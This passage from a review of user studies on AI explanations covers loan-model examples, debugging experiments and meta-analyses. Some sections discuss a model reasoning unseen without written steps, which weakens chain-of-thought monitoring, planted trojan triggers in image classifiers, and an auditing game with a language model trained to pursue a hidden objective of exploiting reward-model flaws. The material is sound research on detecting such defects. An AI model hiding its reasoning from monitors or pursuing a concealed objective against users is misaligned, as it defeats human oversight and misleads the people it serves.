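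The share of people's flags that are justified depends on the model's error rate, even when their sensitivity stays the same. In the loan example, people without explanations flagged 36 decisions, of which 24 were wrong. If only 20 decisions in 1,000 were wrong, people with the same hit rate (60%) and false-alarm rate (20%) would flag 12 wrong decisions and 196 right ones, so only about 6% of their flags would be justified. Loan officers would then probably learn to ignore their doubts and miss more real errors.

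### Reasoning that the reader never sees

People can check a model's reasoning for errors only if the model writes it down. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, including the need to write out intermediate steps. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without written working, solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

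The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, and developers keep improving pretraining. A model that can do 40 minutes of work unseen may give a reader only the answer, or a short account that leaves out the step where it went wrong. The reader would then have to solve the problem again or check the answer against another source, and these experiments measured neither skill.

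## Finding faults in the model itself

A loan officer who overturns a wrong refusal corrects one decision. If a defect in the model caused the refusal, the model will make the same mistake with other applicants until somebody finds the defect.

Suppose a branch that has since closed handled all postal applications and refused nearly everyone. A model trained on those records might learn to penalise applying by post:

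score = 2 × income band + 3 × years in job − 4 × missed payments − 6 × applied by post

Someone in income band 3 with two years in the job and no missed payments would score 12 online, enough for approval, but only 6 by post. The applicant from the earlier examples, who has missed a payment, would score 8 online and 2 by post. Both of those scores mean refusal, so checking that applicant's decision would not reveal the defect. An accuracy test on the bank's old records could also miss it, because the penalty for applying by post matches what the branch did.

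### Planting a known defect

Researchers seldom know everything that is wrong with a real model, so they can't tell whether a participant has found a fault or imagined one. They therefore plant a defect, usually by altering the training data so that the model learns to rely on an irrelevant cue. Some participants see the model's outputs with explanations, while a control group sees only the outputs. The researchers then score one or more of these results:

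- **Rejection:** the participant says that nobody should use the model.
- **Naming:** the participant says what is wrong with it.
- **Repair:** the participant changes the model or its training data so that the defect disappears.

A repaired loan model would give an applicant the same score by post as online. Debugging utility is the difference that explanations make to the repair rate:

debugging utility = share of people who repair the model with explanations − share who repair it without them

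If 30 of 50 people repair the loan model with attributions and 20 of 50 repair it without them, the debugging utility is 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes a related score, the improvement in the model's test performance after debugging. This score counts partial repairs, but it still requires a control group.

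Rejection rates, like hit rates, mean little on their own, so a study also needs a sound model that participants ought to accept.

Researchers also have to check that the model has learned the planted cue. Idahl and colleagues removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews, so that the word appeared only in positive ones. A model trained on the remaining reviews fell to 47.5% accuracy on test reviews containing "movie", no better than guessing, so it had relied on the cue.

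The cue affected fewer than 3.3% of the reviews. Someone who read ten at random would have less than a 29% chance of seeing it. Idahl and colleagues object that many studies avoid this difficulty by showing people only cases that contain the defect. In practice, nobody could select those cases without already knowing what the defect was.

### Snow behind the wolves

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, includes an early study of this kind. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture contained snow or a light area at the bottom.

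Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning looked at ten of the model's predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the model labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

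| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 of the 15 students who had missed the snow mentioned it after seeing the explanations. The study had no control group, so some of them might have noticed it anyway on a second look, or guessed from the repeated questions that their first answer was wrong. But these possibilities seem unlikely to explain why nearly all of them changed their answers.

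The drop in trust is harder to interpret, because the students never judged a sound model. LIME's explanations might have made them more suspicious of any classifier. At least one student also noticed the snow and still trusted the model, since three students trusted it at the end and only two had failed to mention snow.

The conditions were also favourable. The cue was plainly visible in the photographs, and both of the model's mistakes pointed to it.

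### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two more experiments with classifiers that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The posts came from old discussion groups and contained misleading cues. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in the headers of many messages, and 99% of the training posts that contained it were about atheism. They trained one classifier on the original posts and another on the same posts with many of these cues removed. They tested both on new posts from the same groups and on web pages about the two subjects.

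| Classifier | Accuracy on posts from the same groups | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse of the two classifiers scored higher on the usual accuracy test. In the first experiment, people recruited on Mechanical Turk saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six posts and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method that removes words until the output changes. The posts were either chosen at random or selected by a program to cover many important words without repetition. Each combination of explanation method and post selection had 100 participants.

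People were good at picking the better classifier with all four combinations, and did best with LIME and selected posts. General suspicion couldn't have produced this result, because they were comparing a better model with a worse one. But no group saw the posts and predictions without explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

In the second experiment, people tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten participants each saw explanations for ten posts and marked words that the model should ignore. The researchers removed those words and retrained the model separately for each participant, producing ten new classifiers. Five new people worked on each of these, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the third round.

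Accuracy on the web pages rose, although participants didn't know the researchers would test on those pages. The three rounds took about 11 minutes per classifier. Selected posts again led to better results than random ones, so it matters which explanations people see. However, the study doesn't show whether the explanations themselves helped with debugging, because nobody marked words without them. A control group could have read the same posts and crossed out words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting".

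Few later studies have tested repairs with people. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 studies that used explanations to repair language-processing models, four of which simulated the human feedback. According to the review, one debugging system worked better on serious defects, such as gender bias in a detector of abusive language, than on less obvious ones.

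### When wrong predictions reveal the defect

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) compared a sound model with several defective ones. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the breeds the model had predicted, and attribution maps from one of three methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

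One defective model relied on the background of the picture, and another had learned from examples with wrong labels. The table shows the median ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected a model that the researchers had partly reset to random numbers, and a model that had to classify breeds it had never seen in training. In both cases, and when the training labels were wrong, participants based their decisions mostly on the model's predictions and paid little attention to the maps.

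Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using attributions. This conclusion is a little harsh, because people didn't need the attribution maps when the predictions were visibly wrong. A tester who sees a model call a pug a beagle already has a good reason not to sell the model. The researchers suggest that people may have relied on the predictions because dog breeds are familiar.

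The model that relied on the background is a fairer test of the maps. Most participants said that its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. With two of the three methods, this model's median rating was two points lower than the sound model's, although some participants still recommended it. With the third method, Integrated Gradients, the two models got the same median rating. The study had no group without maps, so it is uncertain how much the maps contributed to the lower ratings.

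### Cues that nobody suspects

A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added that control group and tested whether people need to know what to look for. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the model might rely on irrelevant cues.

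Participants saw SmoothGrad's attribution maps, explanations from influence functions or TCAV, or only the model's predictions. Influence functions pick out the training examples that most affected a prediction. TCAV uses images supplied by a user to measure how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as stripes. The table shows median ratings, and a dagger (†) marks results that the researchers report as statistically significant.

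| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 † | 3 † | 4 † | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 † | 3 † | 3 | 2 † |
| Influence functions | 3 † | 3 † | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led people to clearly reject the defective model when they hadn't been warned. After a warning, only those shown TCAV explanations rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues therefore doubt that these methods are useful for finding cues that people don't already suspect.

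The ratings of the sound model, however, suggest that TCAV and SmoothGrad explanations carried some useful information, even if it was too weak to make people reject the defective model. With TCAV, the defective model's median rating was one point below the sound model's, both with and without a warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, so it may have made people more critical of any model without helping them tell the two apart. With SmoothGrad, the difference was also one point in both groups, while people without explanations rated the defective model no lower than the sound one. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to confirm that the explanations helped.

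Unsuspected cues are also hard to find for practical reasons. If a model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, an attribution map can highlight the tag only on an X-ray that has one, and TCAV can test for the tag only if somebody thinks of supplying images of tags. When the researchers tested TCAV on X-rays of children's hands, its scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reliably distinguish a model that relied on the tag from one that didn't. Attribution maps often highlighted the tag even when the model didn't rely on it, so a careful user could reject a sound model.

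*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods, but a high score would not show whether people notice the difference and act on it.

### Identifying planted triggers

Feature synthesis tools avoid the need to find suitable images by generating them. They search for images, or patches to paste into images, that push a model towards a chosen output. If a model has learned to label anything with a fork in it "cicada", a tool that searches for whatever produces that label might generate something fork-like.

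Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether such images help people find defects. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, four of each type in the table. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular wrong output when a certain trigger appears.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
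|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the photograph | A smiley emoji makes the model answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole photograph | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The study compared nine tools. For each trigger, participants saw ten images from one tool and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people tested each tool, and another 100 saw the images from all nine, for a total of 1,000 participants.

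No single tool helped people identify the triggers more than half of the time, and the best reached 49%. The results by tool were as follows:

- **Best:** two methods that use an image generator to create misleading patches, a method called SNAFUE that searches for natural images with a similar effect, and one version of feature visualisation aimed directly at the model's output.
- **Worst:** TABOR, a method from security research for reconstructing triggers, and versions of feature visualisation that build images from wave patterns.
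- **All nine together:** slightly better than the best single tool, but not significantly so.

None of the tools worked for the four style triggers. If people were only guessing on those, an overall score of 49% means they identified about 67% of the eight patch and object triggers. The average therefore understates how well people did on patches and objects.

The task was easier than real debugging. The researchers aimed the tools at the output each trigger produced, while an engineer would have to work out which of the model's 1,000 possible outputs to investigate. Participants also only had to recognise the trigger in a short list. Casper and colleagues add that planted trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, so ordinary defects may be harder to find.

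A later competition removed the list of options for some triggers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that entrants could use any method to try to name four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three, and one named only the spoon. One of the two winners also set a new record on the original multiple-choice test.

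This is better evidence that experts can discover a defect, since they had to come up with the answer themselves. But both winning methods compared the altered classifier with an unaltered one, which made the change easier to see. An engineer who has trained a faulty model from scratch usually has no sound copy to compare it with.

The competition entries still failed to recover style triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one entry, FEUD, which was built mainly to recover patches and struggled most with styles. A tool's success with one type of defect is therefore weak evidence that it will help with another.

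### The auditing game

An auditing game is closer to inspecting an unfamiliar model. One group trains a model with a hidden defect, and other groups try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

The defect in this study was a hidden objective to do whatever reward models would score highly, according to what the model had learned, even when this made its answers worse for the user. A reward model is a program that scores answers, and developers often use one to train language models. The researchers trained a language model on texts describing supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also began to exploit flaws that had only appeared in the texts.

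Four teams investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it didn't find the objective.

Interpretability tools were one of several methods that helped teams succeed. The successful teams used methods including sparse autoencoders, to look for revealing features inside the model, but also searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal unusual behaviour. The teams with access to the weights also had the training data, so we can't tell from the result which kind of access mattered. A fairer test of sparse autoencoders would give all teams the same data and only some teams the autoencoders.

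With four teams, even the apparent benefit of full access could be luck. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the chance that it was the team with the least access would be one in four. Differences in skill could matter just as much. The game shows that people can uncover a hidden objective without knowing in advance what it is, which a multiple-choice test can't do, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed or how much a particular tool would help.

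Later versions use AI agents as auditors. *Would this change your answer?* describes how researchers score a tool by how much it helps an agent uncover the hidden behaviour. They can run an agent many times with and without the tool, which would be very expensive with human teams. The score measures how useful the tool is to an AI agent, which may differ from how useful it is to a person. The results can also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour, and a tool that finds planted behaviours may not help find those that arise naturally.

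## Improvement in task performance

A bank that gives its loan officers explanations usually wants better lending decisions, whether or not the officers could also predict the model's output or find its defects. The most direct test of an explanation is therefore whether people do their own task better with it. But "better" can refer to three different comparisons. Suppose the bank measures how many lending decisions turn out right:

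| Who decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 70% |
| Model alone | 80% |
| Officers who see the model's output | 75% |
| Officers who see the output and an explanation | 76% |

- **Benefit of help:** officers with the output and explanation do 6 points better than officers alone.
- **Benefit of the explanation:** they do 1 point better than officers who see only the output.
- **Gap to the better partner:** they do 4 points worse than the model alone.

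The bank could truthfully announce that explained AI improves its officers' decisions, although 5 of the 6 points of improvement come from the model's output. A claim about interpretability depends on the remaining point, which comes from the explanation. The officers also fall short of complementary performance, which would require more than 80%. The gap between their performance and that of the better partner working alone matters when the bank chooses who should decide, although the law may require a person to decide even if the model is more accurate.

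Many studies compare people who have AI help with people who have none, so they can't isolate what an explanation adds. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of clinical research, counts positive outcomes in 76 of 87 studies that made this comparison with clinicians. The same problem affects a well-known study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists judged the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, point out that the study compared doctors who had both predictions and explanations with doctors who had neither.

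*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies in which a person working with an AI did worse than the AI alone. In one of them, anaesthetists scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the AI system, while the system alone scored 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### When copying the model is the best strategy

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Their model, which gave each word a weight, classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. In each group, 80 online participants judged 20 reviews each.

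| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and model's prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

The highlighted words raised the score by 10.6 points compared with showing predictions alone, which is a large benefit. The statement about accuracy raised it more, by 12.7 points, even though the statement didn't explain any of the reviews.

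Both probably worked by making people follow the model more. People who saw highlighted words gave the same answer as the model 78.7% of the time. The model was 87% accurate, so someone who followed it that often, regardless of whether it was right, would score about 71% (0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13%), almost as high as these participants scored. Highlighting random words also made people follow the model more, though less than highlighting the real ones. Even falsely telling people that the model was only 50% accurate made them follow it more, until the researchers added that this meant 5 right answers out of 10.

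When people can do little better than guess and the model is right 87% of the time, anything that makes them follow the model more often will raise their accuracy. The gain is therefore poor evidence that the highlighted words helped people understand the model.

### When the person and the model are equally good

Copying the model can't produce complementary performance, so Bansal and colleagues designed a test that made copying less rewarding. They chose items on which the model was about as accurate as people had been in pilot studies. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. In the review tasks, they earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by always copying the model because it was right only 84% of the time.

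The researchers recruited 1,626 people, with about 100 in each group. Each task had one unaided group, and everyone else saw the model's answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation of the model's answer, and some saw explanations of its two most likely answers. Others saw the second explanation only when the model was unsure. All participants in the review tasks learned after each item whether they had been right.

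Every group that had the model's help scored higher than both unaided people and the model alone. On beer reviews, unaided people scored 82% and the model scored 84%. People who saw the model's answers and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words explaining the answers scored 88%. By a rough calculation from the reported spread of scores, the highlights could have raised accuracy by one point at most.

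On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the model's answer made more correct decisions when the model was right but fewer when it was wrong. These effects largely offset each other, so the overall difference was small. On book reviews, explanations seemed to help people reject the model's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious, so participants learned to rely on the model less.

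The lack of benefit doesn't seem to be due to low-quality explanations. Some groups saw passages that one of the researchers had picked by hand as the most convincing, and they did no better than participants who saw explanations generated by a program.

These results are consistent with Lai and Tan's. In the earlier study, people without explanations knew nothing about the model's reliability, so getting them to follow it could improve their scores a lot. Bansal and colleagues gave everyone the model's confidence, and following the model more often was then not enough to improve scores.

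### Heatmaps that people can check

The strongest evidence that explanations can help comes from two experiments with professionals in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the second, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which had at least one.

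All participants saw an AI score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect or lesion. Half of the groups also saw a heatmap of the suspicious regions. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items people caught and the share of sound items they passed. Someone who passed every item would score 50%.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | AI alone | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap | AI alone |
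|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Defects or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Right AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory and 4.7 points among radiologists, and both gains were statistically significant. The heatmaps didn't slow people down. Lay people who did the factory task online improved by 6.3 points.

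With heatmaps, factory workers caught more defects, while radiologists caught the same share of lesions but raised fewer false alarms. The balanced accuracy figures imply that radiologists correctly identified about 77% of healthy X-rays with heatmaps, compared with 68% without them.

Factory workers with heatmaps also overruled more of the AI's mistakes, which is what an explanation should help people do. They couldn't have done this just by following the AI more. But the AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, so this result depends on very few pictures. The AI was also wrong about five X-rays, and radiologists with heatmaps overruled those mistakes slightly less often.

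A heatmap may be especially useful for inspection because people can check what it highlights. A worker can look at a highlighted corner to see whether a component is missing, but someone shown a highlighted word in a hotel review has no way to check whether the review is fake.

Neither experiment had an unaided group, so the study can't establish complementary performance, even though average scores with heatmaps were slightly above the AI's. Senoner and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested one type of task with one type of explanation, and that defects and lesions were more common than in the participants' normal work.

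### The same fraud analysts in two experiments

Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts suggest that how common the cases are can matter a great deal. The analysts reviewed purchases from an online retailer. A model automatically approved purchases with a low risk of fraud and rejected those with a high risk, and the analysts decided on the uncertain ones.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed analysts only the details of each purchase, then added the model's risk score, and finally added explanations. Each explanation listed the six attributes that a feature attribution method (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter) ranked as most important. Half of the purchases were fraudulent.

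Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more realistic design. They used the same set of purchases but showed each analyst only purchases they had not seen before. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work. Analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague instead of accepting or rejecting it. Two further conditions used fake explanations, which listed either random attributes or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

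The researchers also replaced accuracy with a score based on money:

share of revenue lost = cost of wrong decisions ÷ revenue from perfect decisions

In the formula, approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the shop $300, because it loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. Blocking a legitimate $100 purchase costs only $80, since the customer may pay in another way. Accepting a legitimate $100 purchase is worth $400, including the customer's future purchases. If an analyst reviews nine legitimate purchases and one fraudulent one, all for $100, and approves the fraudulent one but blocks one of the legitimate ones, the loss is $380 out of a possible $3,600, or about 10.6%.

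| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, half fraudulent | Time per purchase | Accuracy, 15% fraudulent | Revenue lost | Time per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
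| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Score and random attributes | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant attributes | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

In the first experiment, the model's score seemed to make the analysts less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made them faster and more accurate, while explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions. Fake explanations did about as well as real ones.

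Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the benefit of explanations in the first experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that none of the three methods differed significantly from the score alone. The realistic design therefore made an already uncertain benefit look less likely, rather than overturning a solid finding.

The money-based score also shows why accuracy can mislead. Analysts with LIME were the most accurate in the second experiment but lost the most revenue, because they caught less fraud than analysts with the model's score alone. Approving every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. However, the differences in revenue lost were not statistically significant, and each condition had only about 75 fraudulent purchases.

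Much of the difference in speed comes from how the researchers counted time. They added ten minutes for each purchase that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. Analysts passed on 5.9% of purchases when they saw only the details and 2.2% when they also saw the score, and this difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds they saved.

Both experiments presented the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of the differences. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect, for example, that the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by the time they saw the fake ones. Too many things changed between the experiments to tell which mattered most. One plausible reason the researchers suggest is that analysts who expect little fraud may do badly when half of the purchases are fraudulent.

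### Averages over many studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. To put them on a common scale, researchers divide the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. With a small correction, the result is called Hedges' *g*. If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.1 means a difference of 1 point in average accuracy.

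Three meta-analyses cover the comparisons in the loan example. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes nine articles with comparable data. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 370 effects from 106 experiments on many kinds of AI help, with or without explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 27 articles.

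| Comparison | Meta-analysis | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI and person, against person alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Explained AI and person, against person alone | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Any AI and person, against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Explained AI, against AI without explanations | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
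| Explained AI, against AI without explanations | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Any AI and person, against the better of the two | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

As in the loan example, people do much better with AI than alone, explanations add very little, and the person and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone.

Haag's comparison with unaided people included about 4,589 participants, and the comparison with unexplained AI included 7,706. The larger sample let Haag detect a small benefit that Schemmer and colleagues could not have distinguished from zero. But Haag also rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or participants excluded after the fact, and the benefit was largest in the weakest studies. The added benefit of explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28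 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant, so the true average benefit is probably smaller than 0.09.

Explanations can help even though their average effect is near zero. By a rough calculation, the heatmaps in the study by Senoner and colleagues had effects of about 1.0 for factory workers and 0.5 for radiologists. The type of explanation doesn't seem to account for such differences, since Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals, which show how the input would have to change to alter the output. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task. The success of heatmaps in visual inspection is consistent with this, but the idea is hard to test because the studies differ in many ways.

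Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that explanations made no significant difference to whether a human-AI team beat the better of the two working alone. It mattered much more whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The team beat both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments that they cite illustrates this. The same AI accuracy and the same screen layout led to opposite results on two tasks:

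| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, better models will make complementary performance harder to achieve on many tasks. The experiments they analyzed date from January 2020 to June 2023, and models have since become far more capable.

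### Explanations with and without feedback

People may also need to learn when a model is reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the 74 papers used by Vaccaro and colleagues found out the right answer after each case. Only ten papers had conditions with such feedback. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice.

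When people had explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than their better member (*g* = −0.31). When people had both, teams seemed to do better (*g* = 0.30), but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Feedback plausibly helps people use explanations. A loan officer who learns which refusals were mistakes can notice what the explanations looked like in those cases and be more careful when a similar one appears. Without feedback, the officer can judge an explanation only by how convincing it seems.

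None of the studies in the reanalysis randomly varied feedback, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. The estimate for explanations with feedback also comes from only 24 effects, and one paper can contribute many of them. Bansal and colleagues, for example, ran eleven conditions with explanations. Their participants achieved complementary performance with feedback, but they did just as well without explanations. The reanalysis compares teams with their better member, so it can't show that explanations help people who already get feedback.

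Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Even if those experiments show that feedback helps, the benefit may be hard to reproduce in some jobs. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### The best score that the information allows

A team that scores below the model may be using its information badly, or the information may not allow a better score. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these possibilities by calculating a rational benchmark, which is the average score of a decision-maker who has the same information as the participants and makes the best possible use of it.

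The loan officer used earlier to illustrate reliance rates judged 70 of 100 applications correctly before seeing the model's output, and 75 afterwards. The officer and the model disagreed on 30 applications, and the model was right on 20 of those. An ideal decision-maker who knew only the two answers and these rates would always side with the model and score 80%. No one could achieve complementary performance with that information, except by luck.

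Now suppose the screen also shows whether the model is sure of its output. The 30 disagreements might divide as follows:

| | Model right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|
| Model sure (22 applications) | 18 | 4 |
| Model unsure (8 applications) | 2 | 6 |

The best strategy is to follow the model when it is sure and the officer's first answer when it is not. Together with the 60 applications that both got right from the start, this gives 60 + 18 + 6 = 84 right decisions. The new information is therefore worth 4 points. Researchers can calculate the value of an explanation in the same way:

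value of an explanation = best attainable score with it − best attainable score without it

This value can be zero even for an accurate explanation. An officer who has the loan formula and the applicant's details could calculate the attributions (+6, +6 and −4), so showing them adds no information. Such an explanation can still help real people by making the information easier to use. The heatmaps in the factory may have done this, since the program had calculated them from pictures that the workers could already see.

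The benchmark also helps explain why people fall short. If the officer still gets 75 decisions right when the screen shows whether the model is sure, the loss is 9 points. The officer sided with the model in only 11 of the 30 disagreements, while the best strategy does so in 22. Someone limited to 11 would do best to choose them all from the cases where the model is sure. On average, the model would be right in 9 of those. The officer's first answer would be right in 2 of the other 11 sure cases and in 6 of the unsure ones, giving 60 + 9 + 2 + 6 = 77 right decisions. The loss therefore has two parts:

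- **Relying too rarely:** 84 − 77 = 7 points.
- **Failing to tell good advice from bad:** 77 − 75 = 2 points.

This officer would gain more from following the model more often than from choosing better when to follow it. Much the same was true of Lai and Tan's participants, who could have scored 87% by always following the model. An officer who already follows the model about as often as is optimal could improve only by better judging individual outputs.

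The ideal decision-maker in this example knows how often the model is right when it is sure, but participants often don't. Berger and colleagues cite *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) as arguing that many experiments give too little information for even an ideal decision-maker to identify the correct response. Researchers then can't fairly blame a low score on human bias. Senoner and colleagues, for instance, warned participants that the AI could make mistakes but did not tell them how often it was right.

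The benchmark can also be too low, because researchers can include only the information they have recorded. If it is based on the two answers and the model's confidence, an officer could beat it by finding a note in the file that the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake. Researchers would have to include such notes in the calculation to tell how much room for improvement remains.

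## Ratings, automatic scores and simulated participants as substitutes

User studies are slow and expensive, especially when they need radiologists or fraud analysts. Researchers often give people a simpler task instead, ask them to rate the explanation, calculate a score without any people, or replace the participants with a program. All of these substitutes assume that the explanation that does best on the substitute would also do best in the full user study. A few studies have run both and compared the results.

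### Predicting the AI's answer instead of deciding

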